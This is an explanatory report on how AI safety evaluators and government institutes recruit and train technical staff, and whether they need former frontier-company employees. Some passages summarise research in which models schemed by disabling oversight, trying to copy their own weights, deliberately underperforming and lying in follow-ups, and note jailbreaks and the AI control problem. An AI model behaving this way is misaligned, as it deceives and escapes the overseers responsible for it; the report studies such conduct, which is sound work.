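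Money alone may not solve the outside bodies' hiring problems. Beth Barnes has said that METR is short of talent rather than funds, according to Business Standard. METR had about 35 employees then, and has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. That would pay 35 people $450,000 a year each for about four and a half years, though METR also has to pay for computing, offices and other expenses. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes the same shortage across the organisations that might audit AI companies, at a time when a Massachusetts bill would require an independent risk evaluation of models roughly every four months. Too few people have the skills, and some of those who do are unwilling to leave the AI companies. Barnes's remark doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

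### What the contracts forbid

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. Nolan reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing such clauses on some AI researchers for six to twelve months, during which they received their normal salaries but had no active work. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where nearly all non-competes are unenforceable.

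DeepMind's contract terms reportedly restrict moves to rival firms. UK AISI and METR do not build frontier models, so neither would ordinarily count as a rival. The contracts are private, though, and a broad clause might cover any employer that does AI research. The waiting period can also be garden leave, during which the person is still an employee and may have to wait to start even a government job.

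Two departures from DeepMind suggest that non-compete clauses have not blocked moves to outside safety bodies. The Indian Express described Engels as a member of METR's technical staff about three weeks after he left, and Irving started his new job only about four months after leaving. The evidence is weak, because neither has said whether he had a non-compete clause. Such a clause might even make an outside body more attractive, since anyone bound by one would have to wait up to a year to join a rival.

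Confidentiality duties don't usually stop people from taking a new job, but they continue to apply wherever those people go, including to a government. A former OpenAI engineer at METR can use her general skill at spotting a training run that is going wrong, but she can't give her new colleagues OpenAI's unpublished methods or tell them which internal warnings managers ignored. Whistleblower laws allow some disclosures to the authorities, but they don't cover everyday use of a former employer's secrets at work. An outside body that hires someone like her to learn how a company makes decisions may therefore learn less than it hoped, and might have to request the same information from the company through an access agreement.

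Non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of a former employer, could do the most damage to an evaluator. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Leavers normally keep vested equity, so this changes the calculation in the example above. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. After the report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back vested equity and never would. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the agreement was mutual.

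A promise like that would bind someone who joined a nonprofit or a government just as it would someone who joined a rival company, but it would matter more for an evaluator, because publishing criticism is a large part of the job. A METR researcher who had promised never to disparage OpenAI could hardly put her name to a report that found its safeguards inadequate. This obstacle is gone for people OpenAI has released from the promise, but an outside body should still ask recruits from any company what they signed when they left.

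### Which obstacle holds which recruit

Unvested equity is the main obstacle to leaving for senior researchers who are partway through a large grant. Nonprofits and governments cannot match it, so their best chance is to approach people soon after a large block of shares has vested, or to find those who, like Coxon, will give up the unvested shares. Pay matters much less to people who have already become rich at a company. They have to be persuaded that they would do more good outside, an argument that Irving, Benton and Engels all found convincing.

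Early-career researchers have smaller equity grants to lose, and METR can offer them competitive salaries, but they are more likely to lack the experience METR wants. UK AISI has a harder time recruiting them, particularly those who live in San Francisco and would take a large pay cut to move to London. A DeepMind researcher who already lives in London is a more promising recruit because she would not have to move, though she might have to check the wording of a non-compete clause.

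AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, but some roles need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. In late November 2026, AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles, so a researcher who wanted to leave a company for the institute could only send an expression of interest.

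## How have government institutes fared with and without company alumni?

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023. The British one now has more than 100 technical staff and has put people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in several senior posts. The American one has an acting director and about an eighth of the British institute's funding, and has published no recent test results. A company alumnus picked to run it was out within days. It is unclear whether the alumni made the difference, because the two institutes also differed in funding, political support and freedom to hire, and the British one had promises of access to the companies' models before it had more than a handful of researchers.

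### UK AISI: from one researcher to a hundred

In April 2023 Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his PhD to join Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He was its only frontier AI researcher, according to the UK government's first progress report on the taskforce that became UK AISI. Eleven weeks into its work, the taskforce had recruited people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, two safety nonprofits (Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety), and an academic group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Of those five, only DeepMind is one of the three main frontier companies. Professors from Oxford and Cambridge joined in the same period, according to the AI Security Institute.

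Seven weeks later, Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the research team had tripled in capacity and that its combined experience in frontier AI had risen from 50 to 150 years. Combined years are an odd measure of a team, since one professor with 20 years of experience counts as much as ten graduates with two years each. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that the new arrivals included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI models, from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Chowdhury had left by February 2024. *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) reported her departure alongside the hiring of Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield.

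By then the organization had become the AI Safety Institute. It had 23 technical researchers, aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before their release. Irving did not start until April, so the first tests did not depend on him. They may have depended on Leung or the recruits with DeepMind experience, but the institute has said little about who did what.

In May 2024 AISI's technical team grew past 30 people and Leung became chief technology officer. AISI also published its first results, from tests of publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. It found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) worked on the models. AISI also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there.

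The UK AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models by its first anniversary, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). It still lacks the law that ministers had promised to underpin its powers. The institute stressed that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it could not publish every result, because many contained sensitive material. A year later the total had passed 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). If the two totals count the same thing, the institute tested about as many models in its second year as in its first, although it was growing. The number of models is a crude measure, though, because a long test of an agent takes much more work than a set of questions for a chatbot.

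UK AISI's work was more ambitious in 2026. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement, The New York Times reported. It had also measured how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. By July it had estimated that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

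The institute grew partly because it pays technical staff an allowance on top of a civil service salary. Even so, many recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and some called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

The AI Security Institute doesn't publish the share of its staff who came from outside the frontier companies, but its early hires give some idea. Of Rajkumar, Leung, Chowdhury, Irving and Summerfield, only Leung and Irving came straight from a frontier company. The 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* mentioned colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and top universities. Joseph Bloom, who leads the team that was hiring, had been an independent researcher on the inner workings of models. A New York Times caption described the institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", but the article itself described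 a more varied staff.

### Who got the institute its access?

The British chronology doesn't fit very well with one likely reason company alumni would make a government institute effective, which is that the companies trust people they know and give them models to test.

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced in June that the three companies would open their models to government researchers, though the government had hardly any such researchers at the time. The taskforce's first progress report, quoted in *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce*, recorded the companies' commitment to "deep model access" and promised researchers computing facilities to match. So the companies agreed because a prime minister asked, and presumably because cooperating suited them.

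Officials later offered a different explanation, telling Hersey that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". This flatters their own institute, but it may be partly true. A prime minister can probably get a company to hand over one model, but the company has more reason to hand over the next if the first test found something useful. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team and has not had a long company career, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back.

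The institute's expertise did not protect its access to new models in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold them from British testers. In a letter that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express. In October the AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited conversations with the US government for this access.

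Alumni may matter more for what the institute can learn without access. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. The institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, which is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's report unless it learns about general methods and not particular models. If the newspaper is right, former training staff may be the institute's best source of knowledge about how a company trains its models, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements.

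### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The American institute began with a similar division of labour. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House and later took a job at Anthropic. Its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from its parent agency, NIST. The frontier company alumnus was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety in April 2024.

At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop the method of training models on human ratings that made modern chatbots possible. But in March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has directed much of its money and talent to reducing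 the risk of AI catastrophe. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

The reported complaint was therefore mainly about Christiano's outlook rather than his former employer. He had said publicly that he thought there was a substantial chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, which an agency known for neutral measurement might reasonably find awkward. His supporters could answer that someone has to design tests for catastrophic risks, and that people who think those risks are negligible are unlikely to have spent years learning how. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, appointed him anyway. No one is publicly known to have resigned over it.

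In November and December 2024, the US institute and UK AISI published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two governments had agreed that April to share access, research and staff, according to the AI Security Institute. This was respectable output for an institute barely a year old, but the British team had already been testing unreleased models for months, so the joint tests can't show what the US institute could have done alone.

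### Collin Burns and the directors who followed

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. At OpenAI he led a well-known study of whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one, a problem people will face if models become more capable than humans.

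The administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department told Mitchell (2026), as reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to go in another direction and had selected Chris Fall, and it thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Mitchell's sources said this happened while Burns was still onboarding.

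The department gave no reason for changing its mind, and Straight Arrow's account gives one, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The timing makes that reason plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos at the time, so the administration was not boycotting Anthropic altogether, but someone who had just left the company was still an easy target.

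Fall had run the Office of Science at the Department of Energy in the first Trump administration. In April the Commerce Department praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring as the centre's next director. He resigned in July. A Commerce official then told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, though no one seems to have said so when he was appointed. The department gave no reason for his departure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

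Neither Fall's record as an outsider nor Burns's as a former company employee is good evidence against people with that background, because Fall was there for only three months and Burns probably never ran a test.

### A centre that has gone quiet

The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had still not resumed publication and that staff had left. By then it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, which would pay for 40 employees at $250,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

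The American centre still has a role in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before release, and its scientists examine unreleased models from several companies. But it has published little lately, so outsiders have little to judge it by. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private, but outsiders can judge it by the results it does publish.

Control of the centre has also been moving towards the White House. In about April, the month Burns was removed, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Three senior staff from the centre were to move to the White House and report to them, according to an October article in The Information that Reuters summarised. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November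 two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had already been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Political appointees make these decisions, and having more former OpenAI engineers on the staff probably would not have changed them.

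### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Its hiring rules are much less helpful. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. Its first recruitment round for technology specialists, which opened that March, offered fixed-term contracts with basic pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month. Allowances for people who move country and exemption from national income tax make the jobs more attractive than the basic pay alone would, but a DeepMind researcher would still take a very large pay cut.

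Candidates normally have to be citizens of an EU country. This excludes most Americans and, since Brexit, most British people, although many EU citizens work at frontier companies in London and San Francisco. UK AISI, by contrast, can sponsor visas.

Senior posts have also been slow to fill. In late 2024 the Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser at roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month, closer to what UK AISI pays its best specialists. The post was reportedly still vacant in the summer of 2025. The office can partly fill such gaps with contractors, as it does with METR, but it still needs enough experts of its own to judge their advice.

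It is too early to say how well the office uses its new powers. But it could become the most informative of the three cases, because it would show how far legal authority can make up for a shortage of staff with company experience. A developer that must answer questions is less able to exploit an official's ignorance, provided the official knows which questions to ask.

### Do alumni make institutes work?

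Comparing the British institute with today's American centre exaggerates the role of money, because the American institute had about as little money in 2024, when it was publishing joint tests. Congress allotted it up to $10 million that year too. Including both years in the table helps separate the possible causes.

| | UK AISI, 2026 | US institute, late 2024 | US centre, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
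| Company alumni in senior posts | Leung and Irving for much of the year | Christiano | None stated for the acting director; unclear below him |
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $86 million) | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Political support | Strong, with more money promised | Backing of the Commerce Secretary | No permanent head; White House taking control |
| Recent public test results | Yes | Yes, jointly with UK AISI | Stopped |

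The American centre's budget hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, so a budget cut doesn't explain why it stopped publishing. Lack of money may still explain why it never grew as large as its British counterpart. The loss of senior alumni might have contributed to the end of publication, but the administration, the centre's purpose and its chain of command all changed in the same period. Stopping publication is also a policy decision, which can be made even at a centre with excellent evaluators.

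Freedom to hire is harder to separate from the presence of alumni, because an institute that can pay well and recruit quickly will attract company staff along with everyone else. Governments attract few new AI researchers. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, which drew on a survey of North American universities, found that about 65% of new AI PhDs in 2021 went into industry, 28% into academia and only 0.7% into government. These figures cover only first jobs after a doctorate, so they miss people who move into government later and people without a doctorate, such as Rajkumar, who hadn't finished his when he became the British government's lone frontier AI researcher. But they suggest that a government can't simply wait for graduates to apply.

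The shortage would matter more if governments went beyond voluntary testing. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modelled on US aircraft certification. A regulator would authorise each large training run in advance, agree a list of safety requirements with the developer during training, and check the developer's experiments before allowing a release. Such a regulator would need much more than $10 million to hire enough people who understand training from the inside, which is where company alumni have their clearest advantage.

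The British institute grew from one researcher to more than 100 technical staff in about three years, which shows that a government can assemble a large technical staff quickly if it pays specialists more than ordinary civil servants and gives them interesting models to test. Company alumni filled some of the most senior posts, and many other staff came from elsewhere. Because the institute has not tried to operate without any alumni, nobody knows how much worse its work would have been.

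In the United States, hiring alumni has carried a political risk that depends on where they worked. If Straight Arrow's account is right, Burns lost the job because of one company's quarrel with the government, and his time at OpenAI didn't prevent it. A financial tie is easier to deal with than a past job because it can be sold. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic, though his official biography lists no job there. He told The New York Times that selling his stake to avoid a conflict of interest was "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion.

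UK AISI may soon provide better evidence than a comparison between two countries can. Leung and Irving have given up their full-time technical posts, and both of the institute's directors came from government. Its funding, meanwhile, is rising, with the government promising an additional £120 million in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute's technical work gets worse despite the extra money, the loss of its senior alumni will be a plausible cause. If the work holds up, that will be evidence against the idea that such an institute needs alumni at the top. Because Leung remains vice-chair and Irving still advises, neither result would show clearly how the institute performs without them.

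## Could outside bodies train enough experts without the companies?

Outside bodies could probably train people for most of their present work without recruiting from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Without those recruits, they would be worse at judging a company's claims about its own safety measures and at research that requires training a model at full scale. People can learn to do the rest at universities, on fellowships and in junior jobs, although company staff do a surprising amount of the teaching. Outside bodies may find it harder to keep skilled people than to train them.

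### Doctorates and the pull of industry

A doctorate gives someone several years of practice at designing experiments and working out why some fail, but companies recruit heavily among people with doctorates.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced researchers' careers through the employers listed on their papers. It used about 786,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and included only the 60,701 researchers whose careers could be followed for at least five years. About 89% stayed in academia throughout, 3% worked only in industry, and 8% moved from academia to industry.

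The 8% who moved averaged 4.2 citations per paper, against 1.3 for those who stayed. Researchers who published on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, were about 76% more likely to move in a given year than those who didn't. The gap shrank to about 19% once Jurowetzki and colleagues allowed for citations, output and professional networks, which suggests that companies mostly wanted successful researchers, many of whom worked on deep learning. A quarter of all job moves by AI researchers at the five highest-ranked universities were into industry.

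Researchers who left academia for industry became more influential at first, as measured by citations, but their influence declined the longer they stayed. The study compared them with similar researchers who stayed in academia, so ageing alone is unlikely to explain the decline. One possible reason is that companies let them publish less.

Universities therefore kept most of their AI researchers but lost a disproportionate number of those an evaluator would most like to hire. Some researchers also moved back from industry to academia. The data end in 2020, before chatbots made these skills so valuable. Because "industry" covers every kind of company, the study can't show how many researchers went to frontier companies, but it does show that many people with general machine-learning skills work outside them.

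### What a fellowship adds

Universities seldom teach AI safety as a subject, so several fellowships now train people in it. MATS, the largest for technical research, pairs people with experienced researchers in Berkeley and London for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of those who apply get one.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 intake and about 120, or roughly one in 18, received offers, according to MATS. For the track that runs experiments on models, research skill made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Another cohort started in September, and a third will start in January 2027.

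Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave the fellows' median age as 27 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors. About 20% had not finished a first degree, and about 15% already had a doctorate. Most would need several more years before they could lead an evaluation of a frontier model.

By the time it advertised the January cohort, MATS had 631 alumni. It says that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. But the 75% includes safety jobs at companies such as Anthropic as well as jobs at outside bodies such as METR. In an earlier announcement, MATS said that more than 200 of its about 450 alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organisations.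 That total also combines companies and outside bodies, so it can't be used to work out how many alumni went to the companies.

MATS followed up the fellows from its spring 2024 extension after about five months. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate, 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. The percentages would fit a group of about 18 people, so 6% is probably one person. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded.

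Some trainees may therefore be outside the companies because no company hired them. If so, outside bodies benefit when companies hire cautiously but risk losing recruits when companies expand. By January 2026, Kidd said, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year.

### Company staff as teachers

MATS's summer 2026 programme had about 100 mentors. MATS does not break them down by employer, but company staff are prominent among them. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations who share applicants and often supervise projects together. Anthropic runs the session at which dozens of researchers propose projects to the fellows. By autumn, the programme had a stream made up of Anthropic mentors, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS says that participants in these streams often go on to long-term jobs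 at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. That is nearly a tenth of the number of people who have completed the programme.

These mentors seem to be good at training fellows. In a 2024 survey of alumni, MATS found that the most valuable mentors had more experience and more time for their fellows. They included several safety researchers at companies building the largest models. The fellowship also works through introductions. In a later survey on how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned improved skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. If the mentor works at a company, the reference may well go to the mentor's own colleagues.

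A fellowship could run without company mentors, because UK AISI, METR, Redwood and Apollo Research also supply mentors. But it would have fewer places, or the outside bodies would have to provide more of their senior staff as mentors. An outside body may also hire a MATS graduate who has never worked at an AI company but whose only research supervisor worked at Anthropic.

### Learning on the job

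Junior staff at evaluators and institutes learn by working on real tests, often on models the public hasn't seen. Irving recommends UK AISI to people early in their careers partly because its research leaders will mentor them.

The main shortage is of supervisors. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that once a safety organisation reaches a certain size, it mainly considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need for staff but that applicants fell short. They especially wanted people who could soon lead research or manage others. Even the companies are short of such people. Kidd believed that one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports.

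Kidd estimated that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. The field seems unable to turn beginners into experienced staff as fast as they arrive. A shortage of interested people can't explain the difference in growth rates, and more introductory courses would increase the number of beginners waiting to gain experience.

A longer programme may help. In January MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, and it has since opened a residency with up to 30 places a year. The residency is much smaller than the MATS fellowship but better targeted at the shortage.

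### Results from bodies that outsiders founded

The number of graduates is weaker evidence than the output of safety bodies whose founders mostly made their careers outside the companies. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Transluce are examples, though none is a perfect test. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, for instance, spent time at DeepMind during his doctorate, and Transluce's early staff included a former OpenAI researcher.

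Apollo, which MATS counts among the organisations its alumni co-founded, ran one of the field's best-known experiments on deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave six models a goal and some tools, then let each model find information, such as a plan to replace it, that put the goal in conflict with what its developers or users wanted. Across six kinds of test, five of the six models schemed at least once, by disabling oversight, trying to copy what they believed were their own weights, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

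The researchers built the situations to elicit scheming, and in many of them they told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The results show what the models could do, but they are little evidence of how often the models would do it in ordinary use. Still, the design was original and influential, and it required careful thought about behaviour rather than any knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. Most of the models were already on sale to the public.

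FAR.AI's strongest result concerns the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it defeated KataGo by luring it into forming a large circular group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

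The experiment gave safety researchers a clear counterexample to the hope that a capable enough system will be reliable. The attacker had to play a huge number of games against KataGo, which was possible because KataGo is open. A company could block the same attack on a closed model by limiting how often outsiders can query it.

Transluce develops tools for understanding models. In 2024 it published automatically written descriptions of all of the nearly 460,000 neurons (small computing units) in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. By its own account, the descriptions were as good as a human expert's. OpenAI had pioneered the approach a year earlier, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of its older model GPT-2, and Transluce could build on that work because OpenAI had published it. Learning from a company's published research is cheaper than hiring its staff, but it is limited to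 what the company chooses to publish.

These three successes were picked from a much larger body of work, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. But they do show that small teams led by people from universities and fellowships can produce findings that company researchers take seriously.

### Which tasks need the companies?

An outside body that lacks company experience can hire people who have worked at a frontier company, but hiring can't give it company access, meaning permission to use a company's models, records or computers.

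| Task | Need for company experience | Need for company access |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Low | High for unreleased models, otherwise low |
| Red-teaming in a subject such as biology | Low | Moderate |
| Theory | None | None |
| Interpretability on open models | Low | None |
| Review of internal safety claims | High | Essential |
| Research that needs full-scale training | High | Essential |

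Behavioural testing means giving a model tasks and recording what it does. Outside bodies can test released models without special access or experience inside a company, as Apollo's scheming study shows. To test an unreleased model, they need access to it. Company experience can help with interpreting an odd result, but careful test design matters more, and people can learn that elsewhere.

Red-teaming for biological or cyber risks is usually limited mainly by knowledge of biology or hacking. According to *Reflections on AISI*, this work is most straightforward where developers agree on the details of the threat and have already built defences, as they have against jailbreaks that could help someone misuse biology. UK AISI can then concentrate on breaking those defences. A version of the model without its safeguards would also help testers measure what the defences block, and only the company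 can supply one.

Theoretical safety research doesn't depend on skills learned at an AI company. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center looks for MATS fellows with a strong background in mathematics. Another mentor, who studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, says that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". People with both are hard to find, and a job at OpenAI wouldn't teach either skill.

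Interpretability research on open models takes skill and a moderate amount of computing power. Kidd said that almost no MATS fellow was short of computing power, because each had a budget of $12,000 and most spent much less. It is harder to test whether findings about an open model hold for the larger closed ones, because that requires access to a closed model's weights, which a company is unlikely to grant to many outsiders.

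AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers, has moved from the first group of tasks towards the second. When UK AISI began working on it, no developer had such safeguards in place, so company access would have added little. Researchers instead invented safeguards and attacked them in simulated contests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that check their models' actions after the fact, and outsiders can't test those without the companies' cooperation. METR and Redwood needed that cooperation when they examined OpenAI's monitor in the summer of 2026. As companies put more safety research into practice, more of the outside bodies' work will probably depend on company access.

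To review a company's internal safety claims, outsiders first need access to its records and then the experience to interpret them. Any good researcher can spot some flaws, such as the weak survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's risk report. But if a company says that nothing in a training run gave cause for concern, someone who has supervised such runs will know better which logs to request and which explanations sound wrong. One or two such people on a review team of ten might be enough, provided the others listened to them.

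Research that needs full-scale training is the clearest case for working inside a company, since only the companies have the computers and the models. Outsiders can still contribute by dividing the work with a company. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training could make models less deceptive. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to reason through a set of rules against scheming before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate at which the models secretly broke rules or hid information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers also found that the models sometimes recognised they were being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. Apollo helped to design and interpret the study, but it could not have trained the models itself or started the project without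 OpenAI's agreement.

### Irving's "bad take"

Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the safety work he would have wanted to do fitted better inside an AI developer, because of the scale and the deeper access to frontier models. In 2026 he called this a "bad take".

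Irving still thinks some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. He now thinks he was wrong to treat that research as the important part of the field. Company researchers naturally choose projects that use their advantages. This, together with shared tastes and some groupthink, leads safety teams at different companies to pursue a narrow range of strategies. Irving thinks those strategies may not be enough, and that independent organisations might find the ones that work.

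Irving's account is persuasive because it explains how an intelligent person could sincerely hold the old view. People surrounded by enormous computers tend to notice the questions that only enormous computers can answer. His change of mind also carries some weight because it came after two years of seeing the alternative. But he was about to found a nonprofit for alignment research, so he had an interest in the conclusion. He also came to UK AISI with long company experience, so his success there is poor evidence of what people without that experience could do.

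The best argument on the other side concerns tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s, and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had managed it from published information alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Even with that contact, some attempts failed, because the experts didn't know which parts of their own practice mattered.

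A large training run has many more parts than a laser, and companies publish much less about their runs than those physicists did about their lasers. If Collins's finding carries over, a clever outsider with a doctorate and all the published papers will still miss things, and won't know what they have missed. That is particularly dangerous for someone whose job is to spot omissions in a company's account. Kidd, whose organisation exists to train newcomers, agrees that working in a strong research team gives people knowledge they can't get in other ways.

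But the laboratories in Collins's study learned much of what they needed through visits, telephone calls and conversations, without having to hire the laser's inventors. If tacit knowledge of AI training spreads in the same way, an outside body can gain some of it from mentors, joint projects and time spent inside a company, without employing former company staff. All of these depend on the company's willingness to help. The argument therefore counts heavily against a body with no contact with the companies, but much less against one that has contact and no former company staff.

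Strong research teams also exist outside the companies. Kidd's examples of people who launched new lines of safety research include Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood, and Evan Hubinger. Neither has a doctorate, and both spent years at MIRI, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since long before the frontier companies existed. Hubinger now works at Anthropic, so the company gained an expert whom a nonprofit had trained.

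On the evidence so far, Irving's revised view is right for most kinds of safety research. It is weaker for oversight, because an evaluator who must check a claim about a particular training run can't choose a question to suit the available tools, as a researcher can.

### How many experts could the outside bodies produce?

In a simple model, the supply of senior experts depends on four numbers: how many people finish training each year, what share of them join outside bodies, how many years they take to become senior, and what share of staff the outside bodies lose each year to companies or other work. Multiplying the first two gives the yearly recruits. Some leave before they become senior, and the rest are the new senior people for that year. Dividing the number of new senior people by the yearly loss rate gives the total that outside bodies would eventually sustain.

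Suppose that 300 people a year finish training, roughly what MATS would produce from three cohorts of 100. Suppose also that 30% join outside bodies, that they take five years to become senior, and that 15% of staff leave each year, whatever their experience. These last three figures are guesses, since nobody has published good measurements. The outside bodies would then recruit 90 people a year, and about 40 of them (44%) would still be there after five years. The number of senior people would eventually level off at about 270.

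The table shows what happens when one number improves by a factor of two and the others stay the same.

| Change | New senior people each year | Senior people in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 270 |
| Twice as many trainees | 80 | 530 |
| Twice the share joining outside bodies (60%) | 80 | 530 |
| Half the time to become senior (2.5 years) | 60 | 400 |
| Half the yearly losses (7.5%) | 61 | 810 |

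The yearly loss rate has the largest effect on the long-run total. Halving it triples the number of senior people, while doubling the number of trainees only doubles that number. This is because losses both reduce how many recruits reach senior posts and shorten the time they spend there. If the outside bodies lost 25% of their staff each year, an average stay of four years, the long-run total would fall from 270 to about 85.

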